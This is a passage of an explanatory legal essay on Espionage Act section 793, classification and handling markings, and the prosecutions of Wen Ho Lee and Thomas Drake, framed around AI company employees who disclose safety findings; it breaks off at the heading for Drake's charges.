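# The Espionage Act cases of Wen Ho Lee and Thomas Drake, and what they suggest about AI lab staff who report safety findings

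## What the Espionage Act punishes and what a document marking means

The Espionage Act of 1917, passed soon after the United States entered the First World War, is the country's main criminal law for protecting defence secrets. Its best-known defendants are spies, but prosecutors have also used it against people they never charged with passing anything to a foreign power. Wen Ho Lee, who worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, faced charges in 1999 over computer files he had copied. Thomas Drake, an official of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, faced charges in 2010 over papers he kept at home. In both cases, some of the material either had never been formally classified or was marked as less sensitive than the government later said it was.

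The two cases are relevant to employees of AI companies, who sometimes learn of dangers in their systems that outsiders would want to know about, and who work under their companies' own secrecy rules. How far Lee's and Drake's experience predicts what would happen to these employees is debatable, because Lee was not a whistleblower, and a company can dismiss or sue an employee who discloses information but cannot imprison one. Any comparison has to start from what the Act punishes, which depends less on official markings than most people would guess.

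Prosecutors still use the law. On 5 October 2026 they charged James Comey, a former FBI director, with two counts over an alleged disclosure to the *New York Times* ten years earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). Comey's lawyers say he is innocent. Later that month the FBI arrested a contractor on suspicion of leaking to someone who repeatedly posted classified information online, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026).

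### The text of section 793

Section 793 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, titled *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, is the part of the Act that matters most here. Prosecutors charged Lee under subsections (c) and (e), and Drake under (e). Subsection (e) applies to people who possess defense information without authorization, while (d) applies to those who possess it lawfully.

| Subsection | Whom it covers | Forbidden conduct | State of mind |
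|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | Anyone who receives or obtains defence material, or agrees or tries to | Taking material that someone has obtained or disposed of, or will, in breach of the Act | Knowledge of that breach, or reason to believe in it; also a purpose of obtaining defence information, with intent or reason to believe that its use will injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| (d) | Someone with lawful possession or access | Passing the material to a person "not entitled to receive it", or keeping it after an entitled official demands it | Wilfulness; for information as distinct from documents, also reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
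| (e) | Someone with unauthorised possession or access | Passing the material on, or keeping it and failing to hand it to an entitled official, whether or not anyone has demanded it | The same as for (d) |

Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. Under the second half of (e), a defendant can be charged with retention, which means wilfully keeping national defense information without authority. Prosecutors do not need to prove that the defendant showed it to anyone.

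The word "classified" does not appear in section 793, though Congress used it in neighbouring statutes. Stephen Mulligan and Jennifer Elsea, attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, list two of these statutes in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023). Section 798 covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence. Under section 1924, a government employee or contractor who knowingly takes classified documents to an unauthorised place faces up to five years in prison. A prosecutor under either section has to prove that the information was classified. Section 793 instead requires proof that the material relates to the national defense, which is a vaguer standard.

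### What "relating to the national defense" means

Congress did not define the phrase, so the courts have. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid Salich, a civilian investigator for Naval Intelligence in California, for the contents of more than fifty reports. Most concerned the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens on the west coast. The two men argued that the Act covered only the places and things it listed, such as ships, forts and code books. They said that under any wider reading, a jury could convict someone for sending a harmless report on crop yields abroad, and nobody could know in advance what was criminal.

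The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It accepted the government's definition of national defense as "a generic concept of broad connotations" that covers the armed services and "related activities of national preparedness", and it left the jury to decide whether a particular document fits. The law still had two limits. The provisions in the case required intent or reason to believe that the information would harm the United States or help another country, which the justices read as requiring bad faith. They added that a reasonable intent to help a foreign government is unlikely where there is "no occasion for secrecy", as with reports that Congress or the military has published.

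Four years later, in *United States v. Heine*, a federal appeals court in New York applied that second limit. Heine, a German-born American who had managed Ford's business in Germany, spent the summer of 1940 reporting on the American aircraft industry to Volkswagen through forwarding addresses in New York and Lima. He drew on magazines, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers, conversations with factory workers and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. Judge Learned Hand (1945) found ample evidence that Heine was working for the German state, and the court upheld his conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent. But it threw out the espionage count. Hand reasoned that every part of the economy contributes to defence in modern war, so a literal reading of the Act would make it a crime to send a railway map to a British subject. All of Heine's facts had come from sources open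 to anyone willing to collect them, and the armed services had never asked the manufacturers to withhold anything. Hand treated the services' failure to suppress information as consent to its spread, and he gave no weight to Heine's motive or his skill in condensing the material.

Hand stopped short of limiting the Act to "secrets", a word he thought treacherous to define. Later courts adopted "closely held" as the test. Mulligan and Elsea trace that test to Hand's opinion, although the phrase does not appear there. In *United States v. Campa* (2008), another appeals court cited Hand when it described the protected material as what the government "has endeavored to keep from the public".

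Besides proving that information was closely held, the government must also show that disclosing it was at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government, according to Mulligan and Elsea. They draw this requirement from a 1988 appeals court ruling that upheld the conviction of Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who had sent classified photographs to the publisher of a defence magazine. One of the judges, Phillips, wrote separately that classification is "merely probative, not conclusive" on whether a disclosure meets that test. If it were conclusive, Phillips warned, judges would turn the Act into the general government secrets law that Congress had declined to pass.

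In practice, this may not protect a defendant much. Mulligan and Elsea find that judges tend to accept the government's assertion of harm without much discussion, and that a classification stamp is likely to be strong evidence that information was closely held, even if it looks innocuous or is mostly public already. A defendant who merely insists that a document was harmless will therefore probably lose, unless they can also show that the government itself had released the contents or never guarded them, which would give them a real argument.

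### Wilfulness, and why motive is no excuse

In several criminal cases, the Supreme Court has read "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The defendant need not have wished anyone harm. A separate subsection, (f), punishes gross negligence, but civilians are rarely charged under it, and Mulligan and Elsea found only one such charge between 2000 and 2023.

In (d) and (e), the extra requirement of reason to believe that the material could injure the United States or help a foreign nation applies to "information" but not to documents. A person who tells a reporter a fact from memory therefore has one more line of defence than a person who hands over a page containing it. The difference is smaller than it looks, because at least one judge has held that someone trained in the classification system can largely be presumed to know that classified facts are dangerous.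 In a 2006 case against two lobbyists, however, a federal judge in Virginia read the requirement as demanding a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government. Later judges declined to follow that reading.

The split also makes *Gorin*'s reasoning somewhat harder to apply to documents. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge in that case because the Act required bad faith. A charge of retaining a document has no such requirement, so wilfulness is the only safeguard against vagueness. The trial judge in Drake's case found that sufficient and held subsection (e) neither vague nor overbroad, according to the case summaries in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act*.

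None of the three subsections has an exception for disclosures that serve the public. Believing that the public deserved to know is no defence for someone who knew that the law forbade the act. Mulligan and Elsea report that some prosecutions of self-described whistleblowers have failed, but as of May 2023 no court had acquitted anyone because the public interest in the information justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure. Defendants who invoked the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech have fared little better. Courts seem satisfied that national security justifies some intrusion on that right, at least for federal employees.

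The Act's wording also covers recipients. Subsection (c) applies to anyone who obtains defence material knowing that the source broke the Act, with no exemption for journalists or outside experts. According to Mulligan and Elsea, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving and publishing a leak, though it had pursued individuals who were not the original source.

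### Classification, Restricted Data and handling markings

Government papers carry labels of several kinds, and their legal origins differ.

Formal classification is based on presidential orders. Under the 2009 order, information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials delegated the power can classify information in the first place. Everyone else with a clearance can only carry existing classifications over into new documents. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify a document is supposed to leave it unclassified. Classified information is not automatically declassified when it is leaked.

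The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data. The indictment in *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, gives the definition as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. A new weapons calculation is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide that it is secret, and it stays so until the government removes it from the category. Weapons laboratories combine this category with a classification level, as in "Secret Restricted Data" and "Confidential Restricted Data". The Act's maximum penalty is also heavier than that of section 793. Disclosure with intent to injure the United States or advantage a foreign nation can bring life imprisonment,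 and disclosure with only reason to believe it will have that result can bring up to ten years.

A handling marking tells staff where to keep a document and who may see it, but it is not a classification level. PARD, short for "Protect as Restricted Data", was one such marking at the weapons laboratories. Computer simulations there produced printouts and files that were too bulky, and went out of date too quickly, to review line by line. Broad (2000), in *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified*, quotes a 1995 Los Alamos security manual that described PARD as a method for output "not readily recognized as classified or unclassified" because there was so much of it and so little was potentially sensitive. Staff could leave PARD papers on a desk overnight and, unlike with Secret documents, did not have to log their destruction. They did have to keep them on secure premises and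 off unsecured computers. In the laboratory's computer system, PARD ranked at level five of nine.

It is unclear whether PARD material was classified. Broad calls PARD a handling rule rather than a classification, but also writes that PARD material was classified by definition. The system itself was confusing, because a PARD label meant that nobody had yet checked the file, while the Atomic Energy Act applied to any weapons data in it regardless. By mid-2002, the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories, had ordered the category abolished.

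FOUO, "For Official Use Only", was the best known of the markings for material that agencies regarded as unclassified but did not want to release. The National Archives put the number of such markings across the executive branch at more than 100. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) set out to replace them with a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which excludes anything classified under the presidential order on classification or the Atomic Energy Act. The changeover has been slow. The Coast Guard replaced FOUO with CUI only in July 2026 (Barido, 2026, *Coast Guard adopts 'CUI' framework to better protect sensitive information*). UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, set 1 September 2026 as the date for its move from a similar label, "Official Use Only". On 2 September, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the programme, issued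 revised guidance to all agencies (ISOO, 2026).

### One memo with three different markings

Suppose an engineer at a naval laboratory writes a two-page memo about a fault that blinds a ship's radar in heavy rain. A colleague takes a copy home without permission, keeps it in a drawer for a year and shows it to nobody. A prosecutor brings a retention charge under subsection (e). The elements of the charge are the same whatever marking the memo carries, but the evidence for them depends on the marking.

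With no marking, the prosecutor has to build the case from circumstances. Other staff would need to testify that the laboratory limited who could read the memo, and a naval officer would need to explain how an enemy could exploit the fault. The hardest thing to prove is probably that the colleague knew it was unlawful to keep the memo. That proof might come from a security briefing or an attempt to hide the copy. A conviction is still possible because the Act requires no marking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the judge in Drake's case rejected the argument that a count should be dismissed because the document was not actually classified.

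A "CUI" marking on the memo, or "FOUO" on an older one, would help the prosecutor show that the navy was not offering the memo to the public and that the colleague had notice of some restriction. It would also help the defence. The threshold for Confidential is only "damage" to national security, so an agency that reviewed the memo and left it unclassified apparently expected none. That argument is weaker if nobody with the power to classify the memo reviewed it. A prosecutor who doubted the espionage charge could also turn to section 641, which covers theft of government property. Mulligan and Elsea note that it was the basis of a case against a drug enforcement official who leaked restricted but unclassified papers.

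A Secret stamp makes nearly every part of the prosecution's case easier to prove. On Phillips's view in the Morison case, it settles whether the colleague had authority to possess the memo, and it is strong evidence that the navy held the contents closely. The signed secrecy agreement that every cleared employee has on file is also strong evidence of wilfulness. Prosecutors can add a second charge under section 1924. The jury must still find that the memo relates to the national defense and that disclosure could do harm, and the defence can still try to show that the navy had already published the fault.

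The unmarked and half-marked versions are the hard ones for an employee deciding whether to keep or show such a memo, because the legal answer may depend on how a jury interprets the evidence years later. A chilling effect occurs when fear of a penalty aimed at something else deters people from lawful or useful conduct. For example, an engineer might decide not to report the radar fault to an inspector, though the law allows it, because a colleague went to prison over a memo.

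## Wen Ho Lee: computer files marked "Protect as Restricted Data"

Lee spent about eighteen years in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs hydrogen bombs, working on computer codes that simulate how weapon materials flow and explode. He was born in Taiwan, earned a doctorate from Texas A&M University, and became a US citizen in 1974. In 1993, 1994 and 1997 he copied weapons programs and data onto portable tapes, and seven of those tapes were still missing when a Senate subcommittee reported on the case in 2001. Lee did not report or try to expose any wrongdoing at the laboratory, and his lawyers did not argue that he had. His case is relevant because nobody had reviewed the files for classification when he copied them, and the government later charged him with taking Secret and Confidential nuclear data.

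### The search for a spy

In 1995, American officials concluded that China's nuclear weapons had improved quickly. They also learned, from a document given to the US government, that China had obtained classified details of American warheads, including the W-88, the most modern one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), it was disputed then and later whether the stolen details explained the progress. The Energy Department opened an inquiry under the code name Kindred Spirit, judged that the leak had most likely come from Los Alamos, and gave the FBI a list of possible suspects in May 1996. *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000), a joint statement to the Senate by Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh, says the department singled out Lee as appearing to have "opportunity, means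 and motivation".

The FBI already knew of Lee from a 1982 wiretap, which had caught him phoning a scientist at another weapons laboratory whom agents suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee denied making the call until agents confronted him with the recording. He then helped the FBI investigate the man, and admitted that he had sent Taiwan's representatives some unclassified papers stamped "no foreign dissemination". In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos greeted Lee as an acquaintance, though Lee had never reported meeting him. This history gave the FBI reasons to look at Lee, but none of it was evidence that he had leaked information about the W-88.

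On 23 December 1998 a contractor for the Energy Department gave Lee a lie-detector test and told FBI agents that Lee had passed. FBI examiners later read the charts as inconclusive at best. During the test Lee disclosed for the first time that Chinese weapons scientists had asked him for secrets in 1988, and Los Alamos barred him from X Division the same day. Reno and Freeh counted 18 attempts by Lee to get back into the division over the next seven weeks, including one at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve.

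The *New York Times* reported the suspected theft on 5 March 1999. Two days later FBI agents questioned Lee and reminded him of the fate of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government had executed for espionage in 1953. Reno and Freeh later called that remark inappropriate. Los Alamos dismissed Lee on 8 March. The Energy Department cited his failure to safeguard classified material and his contacts with people from "a sensitive country".

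Agents discovered the copied files only because they searched Lee's office that week. They found a one-page list of files in a directory called "kf1", and an X Division physicist recognised from the descriptions that weapons data had been stored in the unclassified part of the laboratory's file system. Most of the files were gone. Lee had deleted more than 360 between 20 January and 10 February, starting three days after an FBI interview, and had asked the computer help desk how to erase the backup copies. Los Alamos staff recovered the contents from an archive by the end of March.

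The downloads had no known connection to the W-88, and by September the government had separated the two matters and begun looking elsewhere for the leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, investigators turned to missile secrets and the Defense Department in 2000. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage in the ordinary sense of passing secrets to a foreign power.

### How the files left the secure network

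Los Alamos divided its computers into partitions named after colours. Staff did both classified and unclassified work on the "red" partition. Only those with a Q clearance, which gives access to Top Secret information and Restricted Data, could use it. The "green" partition was for unclassified work only, and people could reach it from the internet. Scientists often ran unclassified calculations on red machines for the extra computing power and moved the results back to green. Before moving a file, the user had to verify that it contained only unclassified material and mark it unclassified.

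According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, Lee bundled weapons files into 19 archives, marked them unclassified and put them in his green directories. Reno and Freeh say he typed "SAVE" and then "CL=U", for "classification level unclassified", and used a computer known as Machine C to move the file down to the open network. Scientists in X Division had no tape drives in 1993 and 1994, so Lee copied the files to tape on a colleague's workstation in T Division, another part of the laboratory. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. By 1997 the laboratory allowed users to attach a tape drive to a secure machine, and Lee made one more tape, Tape N, without going through the open network.

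The archives held source codes, which simulate stages of a nuclear explosion; data files on how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure; and input decks, which give the dimensions and materials of a particular weapon. Prosecutors compared the input decks to electronic blueprints. Even by the government's account, much of the material in some archives was unclassified, including 22 of the 25 smaller files in File 12 and 42 of the 55 in File 15.

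The Senate Judiciary Committee report puts the volume of files Lee took at more than 806 megabytes, or over 400,000 printed pages, while Voice Media Group's *Spies, Lies & Portable Tapes* gives 803 megabytes. The page count is a conversion from computer storage, since Lee took code and tables of numbers rather than 400,000 pages of reports.

The tape counts differ more, mainly because people were counting different things:

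- The indictment covers ten tapes that held Restricted Data, seven of them missing.
- Citing court documents, Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000) reports 15 tapes, six found and nine missing. Voice Media Group explains the higher number of missing tapes: besides the seven, there were two with unclassified but related information. The two totals fit together if five of the 15 tapes held no classified data and agents had found three of those.
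- A notebook from Lee's house indexed 13 tapes, A to M, and mentioned Tape N, which makes 14. That leaves one tape in the larger count unexplained.
- Shortly before his plea in September 2000, Lee disclosed that he had also made copies. Reno and Freeh then spoke of at least seven missing tapes and "possibly 14 or more".

Lee maintained that he had destroyed the missing tapes.

### Fifty-nine counts

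A federal grand jury indicted Lee on 10 December 1999, and agents arrested him the same day. Thirty-nine counts came under the Atomic Energy Act and 20 under the Espionage Act.

| Counts | Law | Conduct alleged | State of mind alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Atomic Energy Act, section 2276 | Tampering with, altering and concealing Restricted Data (one count per file) | Intent to injure the United States and intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation |
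| 20–29 | Atomic Energy Act, section 2276 | Removing Restricted Data (one count per tape) | The same |
| 30–39 | Atomic Energy Act, section 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data, or trying to (one count per tape) | The same |
| 40–49 | Espionage Act, section 793(c) | Obtaining defence documents (one count per tape) | A purpose of obtaining defence information, and knowledge or reason to believe that the tape would be kept from anyone entitled to it |
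| 50–59 | Espionage Act, section 793(e) | Retention (one count per tape) | Wilfulness |

Each of the ten tapes therefore produced four charges. The Atomic Energy Act counts carried the heaviest penalties, and Lee could have received multiple life sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case*. Those counts were also the hardest to prove. Officials in Washington chose to allege both kinds of intent, although the statute required only one. John Kelly, the US attorney in New Mexico, had warned in May 1999 that it would be hard to show that Lee meant to harm the country.

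Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that Lee passed classified information to a foreign government. Prosecutors inferred his intent from the scale of the copying, the effort it took and the deletions. They also argued that Lee must have meant to harm the country because his copying ended its "exclusive control" of its nuclear secrets. That last argument is too broad, because it would apply to almost anyone who copied a secret file without permission and would leave the intent requirement with very little effect.

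In July 2000, prosecutors offered another explanation. They said Lee may have wanted the files to improve his job prospects in Singapore, Australia, Switzerland, France, Germany or Hong Kong, or may have had no country in mind when he made the tapes. In *Renewed Motion of Dr. Wen Ho Lee for Pretrial Release*, his lawyers, Holscher, Cline and Hollander (2000), called this the collapse of the theory that he was a Chinese spy. Weapons scientists who testified the next month could not agree on a motive either. John Richter, who had worked at Los Alamos for 40 years, said of Lee's reasons, "Stupidity is the best I can come up with." Paul Robinson, president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, thought the tapes were too carefully assembled to be explained by stupidity and called the copying malevolent. Broad reported that Lee insisted he had acted in the line of scientific duty.

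The ten retention counts did not require prosecutors to prove what Lee planned to do with the tapes.

### How the files were marked, and who changed the marking

The indictment lists 15 of the 19 files and Tape N as Secret Restricted Data and the other four files as Confidential Restricted Data. It does not mention "Protect as Restricted Data" (PARD), the handling marking the files carried when Lee moved them. PARD was used for computer output that nobody had yet reviewed. According to Holscher and colleagues, a prosecution exhibit dated 8 November 1999 gave "PARD" as the classification of Files 1 to 19 before the transfer. The laboratory's nine-point scale put PARD at level five, just below Confidential Restricted Data at six and above unclassified material at three.

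The defence missed this at first. At a bail hearing in December 1999, a prosecutor asked Cheryl Wampler, who had analysed the downloads for Los Alamos, what PARD stood for. She explained the term, and Lee's lawyers did not pursue it. They made the point publicly in April 2000, and a federal official told Broad that they were right about how widely the marking applied. *Lee Disputes Classification of Weapons Data* (Pincus, 2000) reported that in the same month they also argued in court that the data was not classified Secret, and asked the judge to exclude evidence from the search of Lee's house, including the notebook.

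The Energy Department assigned the higher levels. Its deputy secretary, T. J. Glauthier, told senators that the department's classifiers reviewed the material "once we determined what had been taken" and found it to be Secret Restricted Data (Glauthier, 2000, *Oversight on the Wen Ho Lee Case*). The review therefore took place in 1999, after Los Alamos dismissed Lee in March and before the indictment in December. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), the defence said that nobody had formally classified the files as secret until after Lee's arrest, but that date must be too late, because the indictment already listed the levels.

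### Two readings of PARD

The defence treated the late review as a sign that the files were not very sensitive. PARD was defined as a marking for output with little sensitive content, and Lee's lawyers argued that anyone would recognise the nation's most precious secrets on sight. They added that even after the review, none of the files was Top Secret. Under the department's rules, that level covers detailed descriptions of critical design features that would enable a country to build or substantially improve a nuclear weapon. Robinson agreed under questioning that Secret Restricted Data could go by registered mail if the sender wrapped it twice.

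Eminent scientists also supported Lee's defense. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said the codes would have "little or no effect whatsoever" on the nuclear balance if China obtained them, because the underlying science was widely available. Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos fellow, called the government's warnings "unbridled exaggeration". Richter testified that 99 percent of the information was unclassified.

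The Energy Department and the FBI read the marking the opposite way. Glauthier rejected the claim that the files became restricted only after the fact. He said everything X Division's classified computers produced was restricted automatically, because the laboratory presumed it contained Secret Restricted Data. A certified classifier had to review it before a scientist could take it out of the division. Glauthier conceded that individual physics models might be public, but said the files combined them with classified data and the designs of specific weapons. Stephen Younger, who ran the Los Alamos weapons programme, testified that in the wrong hands the collection could "change the global strategic balance".

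Both sides overstated their case. Prosecutors told the court in December 1999 that Lee had stolen secrets "sufficient to build a functional thermonuclear weapon". Nine months later, Glauthier told the Senate that the tapes were not a complete recipe for a bomb, since they lacked critical information on engineering, metallurgy and fabrication. Richter also qualified his claim, telling senators that his 99 percent figure applied to the codes and not to the data on materials, though he still thought the loss "marginally harmful, at worst". Reno and Freeh objected that the defence experts had not examined the tapes.

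Official sources still disagree about whether the files were classified when Lee copied them. The Congressional Research Service describes the information as "not classified at the time", but Glauthier had told the Senate that this was wrong. James Parker, the federal judge in the case, never settled the question. Lee's lawyers asked him in August 2000 to strike the classification levels from the indictment, but the case ended before he ruled.

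The defence argument was strongest against the claim that Lee had taken files everyone knew to be among the country's greatest secrets. It is less convincing as a defence of how he handled them. PARD files had to stay on secure machines, and Lee labelled them unclassified without the review that might have justified it. If nobody had checked the files, he had no good basis for certifying that they were safe to move. Reno and Freeh also reported that agents found three classified documents in his office without their markings. Someone had covered the stamp on one while copying it, cut the markings off the pages of another, and deleted them from the third before printing it. That would have helped prosecutors argue that Lee knew what he was handling.

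The retention charge did not require the files to be formally classified. The PARD marking would probably have mattered most to a jury deciding whether Lee acted wilfully and how much harm the tapes could do.

### Nine months in solitary confinement

Parker refused Lee bail on 30 December 1999, mainly because of the missing tapes. Prosecutors had argued that Lee might use a phrase as innocent as "Uncle Wen says hello" to tell foreign agents where the tapes were. The jail in Santa Fe kept him alone in a cell and allowed his immediate family a one-hour visit each week, with an FBI agent listening. At first, Lee and his family had to speak English. Until July 2000, he exercised alone, in chains at the wrists, waist and ankles.

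Reno and Freeh replied that the jail shackled other segregated prisoners in the same way, and that on more than 90 days Lee had spent time with his lawyers in a secure room at the courthouse. In March 2000 a county official recorded Lee saying that the staff treated him very well. Parker, who had urged the government in December 1999 to loosen the restrictions, was not satisfied. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) of 31 August, he wrote that the government seemed to have "procrastinated".

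By then the lead FBI agent, Robert Messemer, had retracted testimony central to the case for keeping Lee in jail. He had testified twice in December that Lee deceived Kuok-Mee Ling, the T Division colleague whose computer he used, by saying he wanted to download a résumé. Ling had told a grand jury that Lee asked to download "some files". "My testimony was incorrect," Messemer told Parker in August, according to News On 6's *FBI Agent Recants Testimony* (2000). He called it an honest mistake. He also admitted he had no evidence that Lee had sent letters seeking jobs abroad, although Reno and Freeh later said other evidence showed he had sent them.

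Parker decided in August that Lee could go home under strict conditions. He pointed out that Lee had given the files on the open network rather obvious names, left them there until 1999 and asked the help desk to help erase them, which made the copying look less secretive than prosecutors had claimed. But Parker remained "seriously concerned" about other deceptions, including the 1982 phone call and a meeting with two Chinese weapons scientists in a Beijing hotel room that Lee didn't report for ten years. Parker called the expert opinions about the tapes "radically divergent" and found all of them credible. An appeals court put the release on hold while it considered the government's objections.

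### The claim of selective prosecution

Lee's lawyers also argued that the government had singled him out because of his ancestry. Their *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Discovery* (2000) described him as the only person the Justice Department had ever chosen to indict under the Atomic Energy Act. They had a sworn declaration from Robert Vrooman, former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, that investigators had ignored white colleagues with similar contacts and focused on Lee because he was ethnic Chinese. They also cited the FBI's application to search Lee's house, which stated that Chinese intelligence operations "virtually always target overseas ethnic Chinese".

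Reno and Freeh denied the charge, and the Senate subcommittee called it unfounded. Its report notes that the Energy Department's list of suspects included white scientists, that Vrooman could produce no documents to support his account, and that his own failure to remove Lee's access gave him a motive to blame others. It also rejects the claim about the Atomic Energy Act as false, citing the government's response to the motion. But it also quotes a May 1999 memorandum in which Kelly asked Washington for guidance because the violation "had never been prosecuted before".

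The subcommittee distinguished between believing that China tries to recruit ethnic Chinese scientists and believing that such scientists are more likely to spy. The distinction is real, but an investigator who holds only the first belief may still look harder at a scientist named Lee than at a colleague with the same record. Lee's contacts and false statements gave the FBI other grounds for suspicion, so his ancestry need not have been decisive. The documents that might have helped to show how much it mattered never became public. Parker noted that the government settled the case shortly before it would have had to give him a large volume of material on the subject.

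### The plea and the apology

On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to Count 57, the retention charge for Tape L, which held File 14. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admitted that he had used an unsecure computer to download a document relating to the national defense, that he knew laboratory rules did not allow him to have the tape outside X Division, and that he kept it wilfully. In his admission, he did not say whether the file was Secret, Confidential or PARD.

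Prosecutors agreed to drop the other 58 counts and accept a sentence of the 278 days Lee had already served, with no fine or probation. In return, he had to explain under oath what had happened to the tapes, answer questions for ten days and remain available for a year. He also had to take a lie-detector test if the government asked for one. The agreement would be void if the court found he had knowingly lied about the tapes.

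Reno and Freeh said finding the tapes was the overriding reason for the deal. They also had good reason to fear a trial. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets the government offer unclassified substitutes for sensitive evidence in court, but the judge has to accept them as adequate. Parker had ruled that alleged flaws in the codes were relevant to Lee's defence, as was a comparison between the input decks and a real weapon blueprint. Prosecutors expected they would have to reveal nuclear secrets or drop the case. Messemer's mistake had also hurt their case.

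Parker questioned why the government had agreed to free, without restrictions, a man it had so recently called an extreme danger. He pointed out that Lee's lawyers had offered in December 1999 to have Lee explain the missing tapes under a lie-detector test. He then apologised for Lee's detention, but not for the conviction, which he accepted at the same hearing. Lee's memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, quotes Parker as saying that Lee had been "terribly wronged" by being held in "demeaning, unnecessarily punitive conditions". ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that Parker also said the executive branch had led him astray and its senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". President Clinton said the next day that it was "very difficult to reconcile" the government's earlier warnings with the plea.

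### The official reviews

The Senate subcommittee's report of December 2001 criticizes everyone involved. It describes the information on the tapes as extremely sensitive and the plea as the right decision, but finds no convincing justification for the way the government had held Lee. Officials had known about the downloads for months before arresting him, yet the FBI never sought electronic surveillance during that time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few words from Lee could endanger the country. The special restrictions on him also lacked proper authority until Reno signed an order on 13 January 2000, more than a month after his arrest. The subcommittee's chairman acknowledged in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Specter, 2001) that its members could not reach bipartisan agreement on a report, so these conclusions carry less weight than unanimous ones would.

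The Justice Department commissioned its own review from Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor. According to the Senate report, Bellows concluded that the department should have approved the FBI's 1997 request for surveillance of Lee. The report also says that surveillance could have led investigators to the downloads. An earlier chance to find them came in 1993, when the laboratory's monitoring system flagged the unusual volume of Lee's file transfers, but the system flagged about 180 users in an average week, and nobody told the FBI.

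## Thomas Drake: papers kept after a complaint about waste

Unlike Lee, Drake had helped an official inquiry into his own agency before he became a suspect. He worked at the National Security Agency (NSA) as a contractor for about ten years and joined its staff in August 2001. According to his 2010 federal indictment in Maryland, his job was to make the agency more efficient and did not involve signals intelligence itself. He held a Top Secret clearance and had signed five secrecy agreements. In each, he acknowledged that he had read the Espionage Act, including section 793.

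### The complaint about Trailblazer

In September 2002, three former NSA officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the inspector general of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Diane Roark, who had overseen the agency's classified programmes as a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee, joined them. Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011) reports that they accused NSA leaders of having "defrauded the American taxpayer of hundreds and hundreds of millions". The money had gone into Trailblazer, a computer system for finding clues to terrorist plots in billions of intercepted calls and e-mails. The four preferred a rival programme, ThinThread, which they believed would work better at a tenth of the cost or less.

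Drake did not sign the complaint, but he gave information to support it. In January 2003, the inspector general's investigators asked him to be a witness. His lawyers later said he exchanged hundreds of e-mails with the investigators, met them many times and often delivered documents by hand. In 2004 the inspector general concluded that the NSA had used its resources inefficiently in developing Trailblazer, according to a 2011 opinion by Richard Bennett, the federal judge who handled Drake's case. This finding supported the complaint about waste, though inefficiency is a milder finding than fraud.

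### From the inspector general to the Baltimore Sun

Drake's lawyer, James Wyda, said his client contacted a reporter because the inquiry had changed nothing. According to the indictment, a "Person A" asked Drake in November 2005 whether he would speak to "Reporter A", who was Siobhan Gorman of the *Baltimore Sun*. Washingtonian identifies Person A as the former congressional staffer. Drake wrote to Gorman under an alias through Hushmail, an encrypted e-mail service, and asked for several promises before he would help, including that she never reveal his identity or rely on him as the only source for a piece of information.

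Prosecutors said Drake and Gorman exchanged hundreds of e-mails and met as many as six times while she published a series of articles about the NSA between February 2006 and November 2007. Prosecutors also said Drake used the agency's classified networks to research future stories and edited drafts.

Whether Drake had run out of official options was disputed in court. At a hearing on 31 March 2011, recorded in *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2011), Bennett repeatedly asked Wyda why Drake had not used the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, which lets intelligence employees take an urgent concern to the House and Senate intelligence committees in a classified setting. Wyda replied that Drake had followed the procedures and had been to the House committee, and offered an affidavit to prove it. The indictment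 complicates both positions, because it alleges that Drake made unauthorised disclosures to Person A while Person A still worked in Congress. The prosecutors evidently did not regard speaking informally to a congressional employee as using the statutory procedure.

### Ten counts, none of them for disclosure

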